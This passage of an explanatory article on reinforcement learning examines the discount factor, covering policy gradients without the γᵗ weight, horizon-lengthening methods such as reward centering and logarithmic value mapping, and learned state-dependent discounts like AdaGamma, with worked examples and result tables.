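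The algorithms without the weight thus behaved as if all steps were equally important, much as they are under average reward. Thomas proves that, in continuing tasks, the usual update follows a form of the average-reward gradient under certain conditions, for example if the policy does not affect which states the agent visits, though in most tasks it does.

### An update that climbs no hill

Nota and Thomas prove that, in general, the update without γᵗ isn't the gradient of any function at all. Their example has two states. In the first, the agent moves on to the second with probability p₁ and otherwise the episode ends. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂ and otherwise nothing. Each probability depends on its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the rates at which the probabilities rise with their parameters. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, and the two updates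 are:

| | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | γ p₁′ p₂ | γ p₁ p₂′ |
| Without γᵗ | γ p₁′ p₂ | p₁ p₂′ |

In the gradient of a smooth function of two parameters, the derivative of the first component with respect to the second parameter equals the derivative of the second component with respect to the first. The exact gradient meets this condition because both derivatives are γp₁′p₂′. Without the factor γᵗ, the derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever gamma is below one, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function.

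That alone does no harm. In this example, both updates always raise both probabilities, so the agent reaches the best policy either way. The theorem covers only the plain update with exact values, so it doesn't apply directly to PPO, which takes several steps on a fixed batch of data, or to methods that replay old experience.

In a more worrying example by Nota and Thomas, an agent must choose action 1 with the same probability in two successive states. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. In the second, action 1 gives −2 followed by 100, and action 2 gives 2 followed by −100. Action 1 is better without discounting, with a total of 99 against −99. It is also better at a gamma of zero, where only the first reward counts.

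At a gamma of zero, the exact gradient gives the second state a weight of zero, so the agent learns action 1. Without this weighting, both states count fully, and the critic estimates only immediate rewards. Action 1 earns 2 more than action 2 in the first state, but action 2 earns 4 more in the second, so the agent learns to almost always choose action 2. This is the worst possible policy with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas use a gamma of zero for simplicity, and they say similar failures can occur at 0.99 in longer tasks.

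*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) suggests a general reason for such failures. Without γᵗ, the update accounts for how the policy changes the value of each state but not how it changes which states the agent visits. The same omission leads the can-collecting robot to search on a low battery when gamma is 0.5.

The failure above also requires the states to share a parameter. A tabular policy has separate parameters for each state, so dropping γᵗ changes the size of each state's update but not which actions it favours. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that tabular policies still reach the best discounted return if the updates have no sampling noise and episodes can start in any state.

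They also work out when dropping the weight speeds up the final stage of learning. This depends on the ratio of each state's share of visits under the discounted weighting to its share of visits in the data. If the average of this ratio over the states is below one, the usual update, which omits the weight, is eventually faster. For example, if two states make up 80 and 20 per cent of the data and their discounted shares are 90 and 10 per cent, the average ratio is 0.81, so the usual update has a 19 per cent smaller error after the same number of steps. If the discounted shares are 50 and 50 per cent, the average ratio is 1.56 and the usual update is slower.

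### Why dropping the weight can help

The exact update makes poor use of data because it gives almost no weight to data from late in an episode. Thomas recommends it only when maximising the discounted return is essential. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the late data help the network learn useful internal features.

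They compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores γᵗ on 12 tasks, each a combination of a simulated robot and a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better on 8 of them, even though the score was the discounted return. They then trained a network with two policies on top of shared layers. The policy that controlled the robot learned with weight γᵗ, and the other learned with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ, so data from late in an episode could affect the robot's behaviour almost only through the shared layers. On those 8 tasks, the two-policy network always did better than the version that only restores γᵗ, and it roughly matched ordinary PPO on 5.

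To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward after the step at which γᵗ fell below 0.05, which is step 59 at a gamma of 0.95. These late rewards barely affected the discounted score but favoured the opposite behaviour. Ordinary PPO did much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks. So dropping the weight can hurt performance badly when late steps differ from early ones, but it helps when they are similar, as they are for a running robot.

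A related set of experiments scored agents by undiscounted return and varied gamma only in the critic. Of five values from 0.95 to 1, the best was always below one. A lower gamma helps partly by reducing noise in the learning targets. But a critic that predicted undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps also tended to do best with an intermediate horizon, even though shortening the horizon doesn't scale down the noise as lowering gamma does. The advantage of short horizons mostly disappeared when the same network had to learn every horizon up to 1,024 steps. This suggests that short horizons help partly because the network can learn suitable features for them more easily.

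The choice matters less as gamma approaches one. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the discounted and undiscounted shares of visits is at most a constant times 1 − γ, but the constant can be large. If every policy has at least an even chance of finishing within 100 steps, their bound is 400(1 − γ), which is informative only when gamma exceeds 0.995, because the gap can never be more than 2. In their tests with neural networks on three small tasks, the two updates behaved more alike at higher gammas. At lower gammas, the usual update often learned faster.

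*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a compromise that bases the correction on the state instead of the time step. It weights each update by an estimate of how common the state is under the discounted weighting relative to how common it is in the data. If a robot passes through the same posture at steps 5 and 500, both visits get the same weight, so the later visit still contributes to learning. The method needs an additional network to learn these weights.

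## How can an agent learn over long horizons without instability?

A lower gamma makes learning more stable, but it can change which policy is best. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to reduce instability while keeping a long horizon. Most of their methods change how the agent learns its values and leave the task as it is.

### Raising gamma during training

An agent could learn the short-term part of a task first and extend its horizon later. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN on Atari games. After every 250,000 steps they changed gamma by the rule

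γ ← 1 − 0.98(1 − γ)

which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2 per cent. Gamma reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, so it must have started near 0.95, and the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100. The table gives average scores at that point, over five runs per setting.

| Game | Constant gamma of 0.99 | Gamma rising to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 |
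| Breakout | 363 | 356 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 |

The Seaquest average is misleading. Two runs with the schedule scored above 11,000, but the other three scored about 2,600, lower than any run with a constant gamma. François-Lavet and colleagues suspect that a low gamma reduces exploration and can leave the agent stuck in a poor strategy. In one Seaquest run where the agent was stuck, a rule that increased random exploration got it out.

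The schedule mostly saved time. By 50 million steps it was 8 to 14 per cent ahead on three games and slightly behind on three others. Combining it with a learning rate that started high and fell gave the best score on all six games, but François-Lavet and colleagues didn't test that learning rate with a constant gamma, so we can't tell how much the schedule contributed. The schedule also didn't make higher gammas usable. When they let gamma rise past 0.99, the value estimates became far too high and scores collapsed.

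OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2, used much longer horizons, which OpenAI lengthened during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a test in which a trained agent with a horizon of 180 seconds of play (about 1,350 steps, or a gamma of 0.9993) was trained further with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 steps, or a gamma of 0.9998.

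One copy continued at 180 seconds as a control, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. However, all the copies started from a skilled agent, so the test doesn't show whether an untrained agent could learn with the long horizon from the start. OpenAI Five also learned with PPO from very large batches of fresh experience, which may be why it could learn with gammas at which DQN failed.

### Action gaps of very different sizes

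The *action gap* of a state is the difference in value between its best action and its next-best one. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposed new Bellman operators that lower the values of inferior actions without changing which action is best, with promising results on 60 Atari games. On this view, low gammas work badly with function approximation because they make the gaps too small.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation on a chain of 50 states with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right. Always moving left is best at every gamma, so any failure must come from the learning process. They used features that each covered one, two, three or five neighbouring states but could still represent every value function exactly. With single-state features, which amount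 to a table, Q-learning found the best policy at every gamma. With wider features, it failed below some threshold, and the threshold was higher for wider features.

They then multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger. If small gaps were the problem, lower gammas should have started to work, but the results hardly changed. They also tested whether the gaps were too small relative to the values by adding 100 to every value, using an extra reward of 100(1 − γ) on each ordinary step and 100 on the last. This should have made performance worse, but it also made little difference.

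With linear features and weights that start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every weight by 100 throughout training, so the agent makes the same choices. This result may not carry over to a neural network with a modern optimiser, which can respond to the scale of the rewards.

van Seijen and colleagues propose instead that the gaps differ too much between states. To see why, suppose the chain has no randomness and a reward of 1 at the left end only. From a state n steps away, moving left is worth γⁿ⁻¹, while moving right and then returning is worth γⁿ⁺¹.

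| Gamma | Gap 1 step from the reward | Gap 49 steps from the reward | Ratio | Gap between the logarithms, in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0012 | 157 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.39 |

At a gamma of 0.9, an error of 0.01 is harmless in a state next to the reward but can reverse the agent's choice of action 49 steps away. Training on squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in all states, and van Seijen and colleagues suggest this may explain the failures.

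The last column suggests a remedy. The logarithms of the two actions' values differ by −2 ln γ at any distance from the reward, so van Seijen and colleagues have the agent learn logarithms of values. For each update, the agent converts its stored estimate for the next state back to an ordinary value, computes the usual target, and takes the logarithm of the result:

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

The constants c and d only scale and shift the result. The term γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite at zero and sets the smallest value the agent can distinguish, which is roughly the value of a reward of 1 received k steps later.

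When outcomes are random, averaging the logarithms of the targets underestimates their mean. If a target is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its mean is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.3. The agent therefore first averages targets as ordinary values, using a small step size, and then moves its logarithmic estimate towards the result. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the agent learns one function for positive rewards and another for the sizes of negative ones, and subtracts the second from the first when it chooses an action. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the full method converges to the ordinary optimal values if the step size for ordinary averaging falls to zero and the product of the two step sizes meets the usual conditions.

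On the chain, the method solved the task at low gammas where ordinary Q-learning had failed. Van Seijen and colleagues also built a version of DQN with the method and tested it on 55 Atari games. On six games used for tuning, this version did best at a gamma of 0.96, while ordinary DQN did best at 0.99. They describe its performance at 0.96 as strong, although the effective horizon is only 25 steps. Gammas of 0.5 and below did not improve the results.

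The mapping lets an agent learn from distant rewards at a low gamma, but the agent still prefers a small reward soon to a much larger one later. Sometimes that preference helps. In one of the paper's small tasks, which had a limit of 12 steps, an agent with a high gamma went for the larger object first and ran out of time, while an agent with a low gamma took the nearer, smaller object first and collected both.

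### Rescaled targets and a gamma of 0.999

The logarithmic method builds on an earlier one by Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*. DQN had limited every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep its targets small, but this can change the task. In bowling, for example, hitting one pin then earns as much as hitting ten. Pohlen and colleagues kept the original rewards and compressed the values with the function

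h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This function turns a value of 100 into about 10 and 1,000 into about 41. As with the logarithm, the agent undoes the compression, adds the reward, and compresses the new target. The function is almost a straight line near zero, so unlike the logarithm, it does little to even out small action gaps.

Compressing the values doesn't change the best policy if the task has no randomness. For tasks with randomness, Pohlen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction, but only for gamma below 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02. They trained with a gamma of 0.999, which the proof doesn't cover.

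They credit the stability at a gamma of 0.999 to a different component, the *temporal consistency loss*. At a high gamma, successive states have nearly equal values, so an update to one state can more easily raise its own target too. The loss penalises any change in the next state's estimated value from the target network's estimate.

Tests on six games support this account. Agents trained without the temporal consistency loss learned faster at first but then collapsed, often with numerical errors. Training was stable without the compression, but scores were much lower. The complete system beat an average human on 39 of 42 games, and on 40 with a larger network. It also learned from human demonstrations, so the longer horizon was only one of several reasons for its success. *Agent57* (2020), a later Atari agent, also uses transformed Bellman operators.

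### Learning the differences between horizons

A value function for a long horizon contains the values for all shorter horizons, which are easier to learn. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split the value function accordingly. They choose a rising series of discount factors γ₀, γ₁, …, and define W₀ as the value function at γ₀. Each later component is the difference between two neighbouring value functions:

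W₂ = V₂ − V₁

where V₁ and V₂ are the value functions at γ₁ and γ₂. Adding up all the components gives the value function for the longest horizon. To find a learning target for W₂, subtract one Bellman equation from the other. The immediate reward cancels, and writing V₂ as V₁ + W₂ gives

W₂(s) = E[(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W₂(s′)]

This is a Bellman equation with the shorter-horizon value in place of the reward. If every reward is 1 and the discount factors are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, the full values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the components are 1, 1, 2 and 4.

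Splitting the values can improve learning when the components use different settings. Romoff and colleagues prove that, with linear features and the same settings for every component, the sum is identical to what ordinary TD learning produces. With different settings, components with short horizons can bootstrap after fewer steps, which reduces noise but passes on errors from the shorter-horizon estimates.

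They added the method to PPO and tested it on nine Atari games with frequent rewards, using 0.99 as the largest discount factor. The table shows some results for the better of their two versions.

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | Ordinary PPO | PPO with separate components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 29,014 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 2,241 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 13,092 |
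| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 3,291 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,440 |

The method did worst on the two games with the fewest rewards, probably because the short-horizon components there had little to learn from and biased the rest. Using only two components and lengthening the shorter horizon raised its scores on these games to those of ordinary PPO. Since the Atari tests never used a discount factor above 0.99, they show better learning at the usual horizon but not that the method makes longer horizons stable. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extends the method to Q-learning, but with one-step targets, because multi-step targets are hard to use with off-policy data.

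### Fewer links in the chain

Using an *n-step return* as the target, which means bootstrapping after n steps, reduces the accumulation of errors because information from a distant reward passes through fewer estimates. If the reward is 4,096 steps away, the information passes through 4,096 estimates with one-step targets but only 64 with 64-step targets. Using n-step returns also made soft divergence much rarer for Q-learning on Atari.

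In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained DQN without discounting on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered all states evenly. As the lock grew, one-step DQN deteriorated faster than 64-step DQN. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target network updates helped little or not at all.

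A designer who watches only an agent's TD error could miss large errors in its value estimates, because each estimate can be nearly consistent with the next while all of them are far from the true values.

More data didn't solve the problem either. Park and colleagues trained several offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion transitions per task. None of the standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters didn't solve that task. A low guidance factor helps when data are scarce, but data were plentiful here, so these failures have a different cause.

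Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets improved results on many of the tasks, with the same network and training objective. The cube task also needed a simpler policy. In SHARSA, Park and colleagues' method, one network generates several states that the agent could reach n steps later, and a value function selects the best. Another network, trained to imitate the data, chooses the actions that lead there. Each value update spans n steps, and neither network has to learn the whole route. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though they did not solve them all.

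In offline learning, n-step returns can make a good action look bad if the recorded agent blundered in the steps that followed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple tasks without randomness and with unlimited data. For example, if two routes give identical rewards for ten steps and differ only on the eleventh, a learner that scores ten-step segments without estimating what follows can't tell which route is better.

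### Building the horizon backwards

If a task has a known last step, an agent can learn the values for that step first and work backwards. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, do this for robot safety. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to an obstacle, with failure at zero or below. The value of a state at step k is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if its controller acts as well as possible and disturbances, such as wind, are as bad as possible:

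V(x, k) = min[ℓ(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(x′, k + 1)]

V(x, K) = ℓ(x)

Here x′ is the next state and K is the last step. As in any task with a fixed number of steps, the equation needs no discount factor for convergence. The values also can't grow with the horizon, since they are minimum margins rather than sums.

A neural network still makes errors that can spread backwards, so Feng and colleagues divide the horizon into windows of several steps and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. Within a window, they extend the horizon back one step at a time. To find good controls, they simulate the next state with each control at its upper and lower limit, compare the values, and train a policy network to imitate the better choice. They do the same for the disturbances and then update the values. After completing a window, they correct its values against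 simulated runs and freeze its networks, so the earlier window learns from a fixed target.

Feng and colleagues report accurate values and more stable training than existing learning-based methods on problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also transferred a controller to a small physical race car. The approach requires a fixed horizon and a model or simulator that can start from arbitrary states, and an agent that learns only from its own continuous experience has neither.

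### Subtracting the average reward

For tasks that never end, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, remove the part of the value that grows with the horizon. Let g be a policy's average reward per step, and assume it is the same from every starting state. Each expected reward can be written as g plus its difference from g. Since g + γg + γ²g + … equals g/(1 − γ), the value of a state is

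v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + E[(r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …]

The first term is the same in every state, so it has no effect on which action is best. The rest is the *centred value*. It stays small because the starting state matters less and less over time, so expected rewards approach g and their differences from it approach zero. For the can-collecting robot's best policy, g is 1.667:

| Gamma | Value of a high battery | Value of a low battery | g/(1 − γ) | Centred value, high | Centred value, low |
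|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.95 | 15.25 | 16.67 | 0.28 | −1.41 |
| 0.99 | 166.94 | 165.28 | 166.67 | 0.28 | −1.39 |
| 0.999 | 1,666.94 | 1,665.28 | 1,666.67 | 0.28 | −1.39 |

A network that learns centred values doesn't have to find a difference of less than 2 between numbers in the thousands.

The agent doesn't know the average reward g, so it keeps an estimate and subtracts the estimate from every reward. A running average of observed rewards works if the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. With off-policy data, the running average reflects the policy that collected the data instead. In a seven-state test where the true average was 0.25, data from a policy that favoured the more rewarding side gave an estimate of about 0.5. At a gamma of 0.99, this error shifts every value by about 25. Naik and colleagues therefore adjust the estimate by a fraction of the TD error, which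 brought the estimate much closer to 0.25 in the same test.

They tested Q-learning on a queueing task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priorities for a limited number of servers. Without centering, performance deteriorated as gamma approached one. With it, performance kept improving up to a gamma of one over a wide range of settings. The learned values were also far smaller:

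| Gamma | Typical learned value without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.5 | 0.51 |

Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 should have multiplied the uncentred value by about ten, to nearly 2,700. It reached only about half that, which suggests the agent was still learning the constant when training ended.

Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward considerably changed how fast ordinary Q-learning learned but hardly affected the centered version. Naik and colleagues found similar patterns in three other small tasks, two of which they also tested with neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. It also found that centering helps at large discount factors and removes the harm from adding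 a large constant to the rewards.

Centering could also make it easier to change gamma during training. Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 normally leaves every learned value about ten times too small, but centering lets the agent recompute the constant immediately. In the robot's high-battery state, adding the old centred value of 0.28 to the new constant of 1,666.67 gives 1,666.95, which is very close to the true value. Naik and colleagues suggest this use but leave it to future work.

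Reward centering doesn't remove errors that favour one action over another, and it can ruin a task that ends. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Its average reward is −1, so subtracting the average makes every reward zero, and the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

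## Can an agent learn which states to discount more?

A single discount factor treats every bootstrapped target alike, although the estimate V(s′) inside the target is more reliable in some states than in others. Suppose a task has no discounting of its own, and two states each lead to a next state whose true value is 10. The estimate of that value has random errors with a standard deviation σ of 1 after state A and 5 after state B. Multiplying the estimate by gamma adds a bias but shrinks the noise, so the expected squared error is

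100(1 − γ)² + γ²σ²

The lowest error is 0.99 for state A, at a gamma of 0.99, and 20 for state B, at a gamma of 0.80. The best shared gamma, 0.885, raises the error to 2.1 for A and 20.9 for B. The increase is larger for A, the state with reliable estimates.

The agent doesn't know these error sizes, so it has to learn the factors or set them by some rule.

### Early attempts

Yoshida, Uchibe and Doya (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with state-dependent discount factor*, combined state-dependent discount factors with a variant of Q-learning. The *FY2012 Annual Report* of OIST, their research institute in Okinawa, describes the work. They proved that the variant converges, and they searched for good factors with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the candidates whose agents perform best. In a small simulation, the evolved factors performed better than a constant one. To the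 researchers' surprise, the evolved factors had no clear relation to the environment's layout.

Gradients can replace this trial and error. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) update the agent with the current gamma, score the updated agent on other experience with a fixed reference gamma, and calculate how a change in the current gamma would have changed that score. For example, suppose the reward is 1, V(s) and V(s′) are both 10, and the current gamma is 0.95. The target is 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves V(s) to 10.05. If a later return from s, calculated with the reference gamma of 0.99, is 10.9, V(s) is still too low. A higher gamma would have raised it further, so the method raises gamma.

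Xu and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games, using a single gamma that was the same for all states but could change during training. The table gives median scores as a percentage of human performance.

| Start of each test game | Constant 0.99 | Constant 0.995 | Learned, reference 0.99 | Learned, reference 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A position from human play | 144% | 212% | 233% | 268% |
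| After some random idle moves | 192% | 257% | 281% | 276% |

Tuning the constant by hand produced much of the improvement. The method also needed the current gamma as an input to the policy and value networks. Without that input, the median score from human starting positions fell from 268 to 183 per cent, probably because the networks' estimates still reflected earlier values of gamma.

In a small prediction task, Xu and colleagues learned a separate discount factor for each state. The task had ten states in a row, alternating between a steady reward of 0.1 and a random reward that averaged zero. The method learned low factors for the noisy states and high ones for the others. But state-dependent settings brought no significant benefit in their preliminary deep learning experiments. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) later extended the approach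 from gamma to the whole learning target, which a neural network produces.

An agent can also keep gamma fixed and vary how far it plans. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied agents that use a model to simulate a few steps ahead before they bootstrap. Their method measures the distance between the predicted and actual next states and uses TD learning to estimate how this error accumulates from each state. It then averages the value estimates from all simulation lengths h up to a maximum, with weights proportional to exp(−error(h)/τ), where τ controls how strongly errors reduce the weight.

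If the agent can simulate at most five steps and its model is perfect, all six lengths from zero to five get equal weight, so the average is 2.5 steps. If each simulated step adds an error of 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, the average falls to about 0.6 steps. Xiao and colleagues tested the method in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was correct in three rooms and random in the fourth. The agent stopped simulating in the fourth room and learned faster than DQN, while a version that always simulated five steps diverged. When the agent had to learn its model during training, the method gave no advantage until Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors.

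### How a learned discount can collapse

*AdaGamma*, a paper from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the retailer JD.com, explains why the most direct way to learn a state-dependent discount fails. This method trains a neural network to take the state as input and output a discount, γ(s), that reduces the squared TD error. The discount multiplies part of the target, so the network can reduce the error by changing the target.

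Suppose the same transition has a reward of 1, and V(s) and V(s′) are both estimated at 10. At a gamma of 0.99, the target is 10.9 and the TD error is 0.9. If V(s′) is right, V(s) should rise. But lowering gamma to 0.9 makes the target 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the error disappears and V(s) stays too low.

If V(s) were too high, the same loss would push gamma up, so this example alone doesn't explain a general decline in gamma. Noise in V(s′), however, always pushes gamma down, because a lower gamma reduces the noise's contribution to the loss. Random errors in V(s′) with a standard deviation of 2 add (2γ)² to the expected squared error, which is 3.92 at a gamma of 0.99 and 3.24 at 0.9.

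Training the discount on separate data doesn't solve the problem. *AdaGamma* includes a version that updates the value network on half of each batch and trains the discount on the TD errors in the other half. When this version was used with SAC, an actor-critic method, the average discount fell to 0.9, the lowest value allowed, on all three main tasks. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a fixed reference gamma, so changing the learned gamma doesn't change the objective used to evaluate it.

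### Matching a longer return

*AdaGamma* also uses an outside standard. A small network with two layers produces a number g(s) for each state, and a sigmoid function σ converts it to a value between zero and one. In most of the experiments the discount is

γ(s) = 0.9 + 0.099 × σ(g(s))

so it lies between 0.9 and 0.999, which corresponds to effective horizons of 10 to 1,000 steps. Training minimises the *return-consistency* loss:

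[r + γ(s)V(s′) − G]²

Here G is an n-step return, usually with n = 5, computed with a separate reference discount γ̄. Training treats V(s′) and G as fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by moving the one-step estimate closer to G.

Write G as r + γ̄G′, where G′ is the part of the return that starts at the next state. For a single transition, the loss is zero when

γ(s) = γ̄ × G′/V(s′)

In the example, γ̄ is 0.98 and V(s′) is 10. If G′ is also 10, the best discount is 0.98, and lowering it to 0.9 would cause an error of 0.8. If the later rewards and estimates give a G′ of 9.5, the best discount is 0.931.

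Once the value estimates are accurate, G′ equals V(s′) on average, and the formula gives γ̄ as the best discount in every state. Differences in the learned discount between states therefore come mainly from errors in the current estimates. If V(s′) equals a true value v plus random error independent of G′, the best discount is γ̄ × v²/(v² + σ²), where σ is again the standard deviation of the error. This is the same shrinkage as for states A and B. In SAC, G′ also comes from stored experience, so it partly reflects the behaviour of older policies.

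The reference discount starts at 0.98. In the main SAC experiments, after a warm-up period, it moves a tenth of the way towards the average learned discount every five episodes. The overall level of the discounts can therefore drift, because any constant discount satisfies the return-consistency loss once the values are accurate. Three small penalties discourage discounts that are far from a chosen target, vary widely between states, or lie near their limits.

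Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping the policy random and uses the lower of two value estimates. *AdaGamma* replaces the constant gamma in SAC's learning target with a state-dependent γ(s) and leaves the policy update unchanged.

The change to PPO goes further. PPO estimates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average, by adding up the TD errors δ that follow:

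Aₜ = δₜ + γ(sₜ)λAₜ₊₁

The constant λ, here 0.95, reduces the weight of later TD errors. With gamma at 0.99 for every step, an error five steps later has a weight of 0.74. If gamma is 0.9 for one of those five steps, the weight falls to 0.67. *AdaGamma* calculates the discounts once per batch of experience and holds them fixed while PPO reuses that batch.

### Testing for collapse

To compare the two losses, *AdaGamma* trained SAC agents on a simulated navigation task in which a robot earns rewards for reaching goals and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. Each version ran for 300,000 steps with five random seeds and a fixed reference discount. The spread is the standard deviation of the discount across 2,048 test states.

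| Loss for the discount network | Extra penalties | Spread across states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return consistency | Yes | 0.022 | 27.2 |
| Return consistency | No | 0.024 | 27.2 |
| Squared TD error | Yes | 0.0014 | 26.4 |
| Squared TD error | No | 0.0000 | 26.1 |

With the penalties, the TD-error loss gave nearly every state a discount of about 0.911. Without them, every discount fell to 0.9. Return consistency prevented this collapse with or without the penalties. Its discounts averaged 0.971, and values one standard deviation below and above that average correspond to horizons of about 20 and 140 steps.

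This is good evidence that the TD-error loss causes the collapse. It is weaker evidence that preventing the collapse helps, since the collapsed agents' returns were only 3 to 4 per cent lower.

### Do the scores improve?

The main experiments trained SAC for a million steps on Humanoid and Ant, two simulated walking robots. One baseline used a simple rule instead of a trained discount network: it lowered the discount factor where SAC's two value networks disagreed. OPRIDE uses a similar method for offline learning. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five seeds.

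| Discount | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.99 | 5,371 ± 11 | 3,101 ± 748 |
| Constant equal to AdaGamma's average | 5,830 ± 7 | 3,462 ± 1,803 |
| Best constant tested | 6,346 ± 15 | 3,779 ± 645 |
| Disagreement rule | 6,606 ± 60 | 3,621 ± 188 |
| AdaGamma | 6,908 ± 22 | 4,130 ± 1,155 |

On Humanoid, changing the constant discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 gives nearly two thirds of AdaGamma's improvement, and the disagreement rule gives about 80 per cent of it. AdaGamma still scores 9 per cent above the best constant, far more than the reported spread between seeds.

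But that spread may understate the real variation. Constants of 0.985 and 0.986 have horizons of 67 and 71 steps, yet their Humanoid scores differ by 220 points, about ten times the larger of their standard deviations. Such a small change in gamma is unlikely to cause a difference that large.

The Ant result is weaker. AdaGamma's lead over the constant discount factor of 0.99 is about 1.7 standard errors, and its lead over the best constant is 0.6 standard errors. With five seeds, either lead could be due to chance.

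PPO's scores rose less, from 412 to 477 on Humanoid and from 990 to 1,172 on Ant. *AdaGamma* concludes that its discounts outperform matched constants in every case, but the PPO test on Humanoid doesn't support this because the constants weren't matched. They were all 0.995 or higher, while the learned discount averaged 0.9846. On Acrobot, a small swinging-arm task, PPO's average score fell from −95 to −115 with AdaGamma.

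On the navigation task, SAC's reward barely changed, but its average safety cost fell from 52.5 to 29.4. The costs varied so much that this difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The advantage also depended on the length of the return G. With 10 and 20 steps instead of five, the costs were 56 and 58 respectively, slightly worse than with a constant discount factor of 0.99.

The average learned discount in this experiment was 0.9989, just below the limit of 0.999, so the spread across states can't exceed about 0.004, compared with 0.022 in the collapse test. A matched constant discount still had a higher cost, at 53.2, but differences between states may not be the reason. AdaGamma's discount also changed during training, and a rising discount can help even when it is the same in every state, as it did in some Atari games. A fairer control would use AdaGamma's average discount at each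 stage of training for all states.

### The live test and the proofs

*AdaGamma* also reports a four-week trial on JD Logistics, where SAC chose which coupons to offer customers. About a million users took part, half with ordinary SAC and half with AdaGamma. The company balanced the groups by order history and coupon use. Every week, recommendations increased orders per user more with AdaGamma than with ordinary SAC. Coupon spending as a share of sales differed by less than 0.1 per cent between the groups, so larger subsidies don't explain the result.

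A randomised trial of this size is strong evidence that one deployed system outperformed the other. It doesn't show that state-dependent discounting was responsible, because no group received SAC with a better constant discount factor or a simple schedule for changing it. The paper reports statistically significant gains but doesn't state their size in its text.

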